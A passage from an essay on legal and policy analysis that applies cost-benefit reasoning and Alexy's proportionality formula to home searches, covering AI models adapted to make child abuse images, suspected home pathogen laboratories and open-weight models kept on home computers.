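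Posner's method makes the guessed probability of an attack explicit, but that probability can still be tiny. For an attack that would kill everybody, the same calculation requires a chance of only one in 16 million, which is too small for anyone to confirm or refute.

At such odds, the risk that the precaution itself could cause a disaster becomes important. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses hazards whose probability nobody knows and mentions AI as a possible example, warns that eliminating the worst case, though tempting, causes serious problems if it would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create uncertain new risks. Permanent surveillance of homes could do all three. It would be expensive and would discourage useful research, and, as Bostrom acknowledges, a future government could use it to crush its opponents.

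In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. Nobody can verify that figure either. But if a standing search force raised the yearly chance of a regime that killed ten million people by one in a million, it would cause ten expected deaths a year, more than the eight it averted. Several governments have killed millions of their own subjects, but no private attacker has killed that many people.

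Small chances of vast harm still warrant precautions, preferably ones that carry little catastrophic risk themselves and that a later government can easily undo, such as screening customers' orders for synthetic DNA. Anyone who cites such a chance to justify entering homes should have to show how the attack could happen and why less intrusive precautions would not stop it.

### A tool built to make child abuse images

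Britain's new offence covers AI models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Its aim is plainly legitimate, because some of these models generate images of real, identifiable children. Seizure is suitable even though other copies exist, because it stops the holder from making more images. Website hosts can remove the models they find but not copies on private drives, so less intrusive controls are not enough.

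The danger is serious and the evidence reliable, which gives a score of 4 in Alexy's formula. Searching a suspect's home and devices is also a serious intrusion, so the two sides tie. Individual suspicion breaks the tie, for example when the suspect has paid somebody who sells these models. The suspect is probably implicated in the harm, and hardly anyone loses a lawful use of such a tool. A judge should be willing to grant a warrant. Other people in the household may have done nothing, so officers should return their devices quickly.

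Scanning every home computer for the same models would fail. If software checked the computers in 10 million homes and wrongly flagged one home in 1,000, it would connect about 10,000 innocent households with child abuse. People could lose their jobs or their children before anyone corrected the mistake.

### A home laboratory suspected of holding pathogens

A chance observation and a tip led officials to the Reedley and Las Vegas laboratories. With such evidence, officials can pursue the specific aim of finding out whether the vials in one building endanger the people nearby. Entering the building serves that aim only if they have laboratory staff ready to test what they find. They should first consider whether questioning the owner, checking suppliers' records or sampling the air would settle the matter, but there may be no time for this if visitors to the building have fallen ill.

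The balance strongly favours entry. If a search is a thousandth as bad as a death and the vials could kill 1,000 people, a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths is enough to justify the search. An operation in protective suits that keeps a family out of its home for days is much worse than an ordinary search, but even if it were 100 times worse, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough. Unexplained illness and the owner's link to an earlier illegal laboratory could together easily raise the chance above that.

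Alexy's three-step scale produces a different result. A serious danger supported by plausible evidence, weighed against a serious intrusion, scores only 0.5, because the scale puts five deaths and 5,000 in the same grade. His nine-step scale can distinguish them. If a possible mass killing scores 256 and the search of one house scores 64, the result on plausible evidence is 2, and officers may search the house.

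This reasoning does not extend to everyone who keeps a freezer or a microscope at home, because owning common equipment is almost no evidence of danger. It also no longer justifies the authorities' actions once tests show that the material is harmless. They should then let the family back in, pay for the damage and drop the matter. In the case of Steve Kurtz, prosecutors kept pursuing the matter for almost four years.

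### A general-purpose open-weight model on a home computer

Preventing AI-assisted attacks is a legitimate aim, but searching homes for a published model fails the suitability step, because the owner can download it again. Such searches also fail the necessity step, because developers can filter training data and test models before publication, which doesn't require entering anyone's home.

General home searches also fail the balancing test. The trials of AI help for novices provide plausible evidence of a serious danger, so the searches score 0.5. As models improve, the evidence may become reliable and the score may rise to 1. Even then, the searches would remain unsuitable because files would be just as easy to copy.

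The hardest version of this case is a model that could do catastrophic damage whatever its owner intended. A ban on possessing it might be reasonable, but officers still could not collect millions of copies. The danger would be a strong reason to stop the developer from publishing the model.

Police can still seize a computer from someone they suspect, on specific evidence, of planning an attack. The warrant would rest on evidence of the plot, so it would not allow police to seize the computer of a neighbour who had only downloaded the same model.
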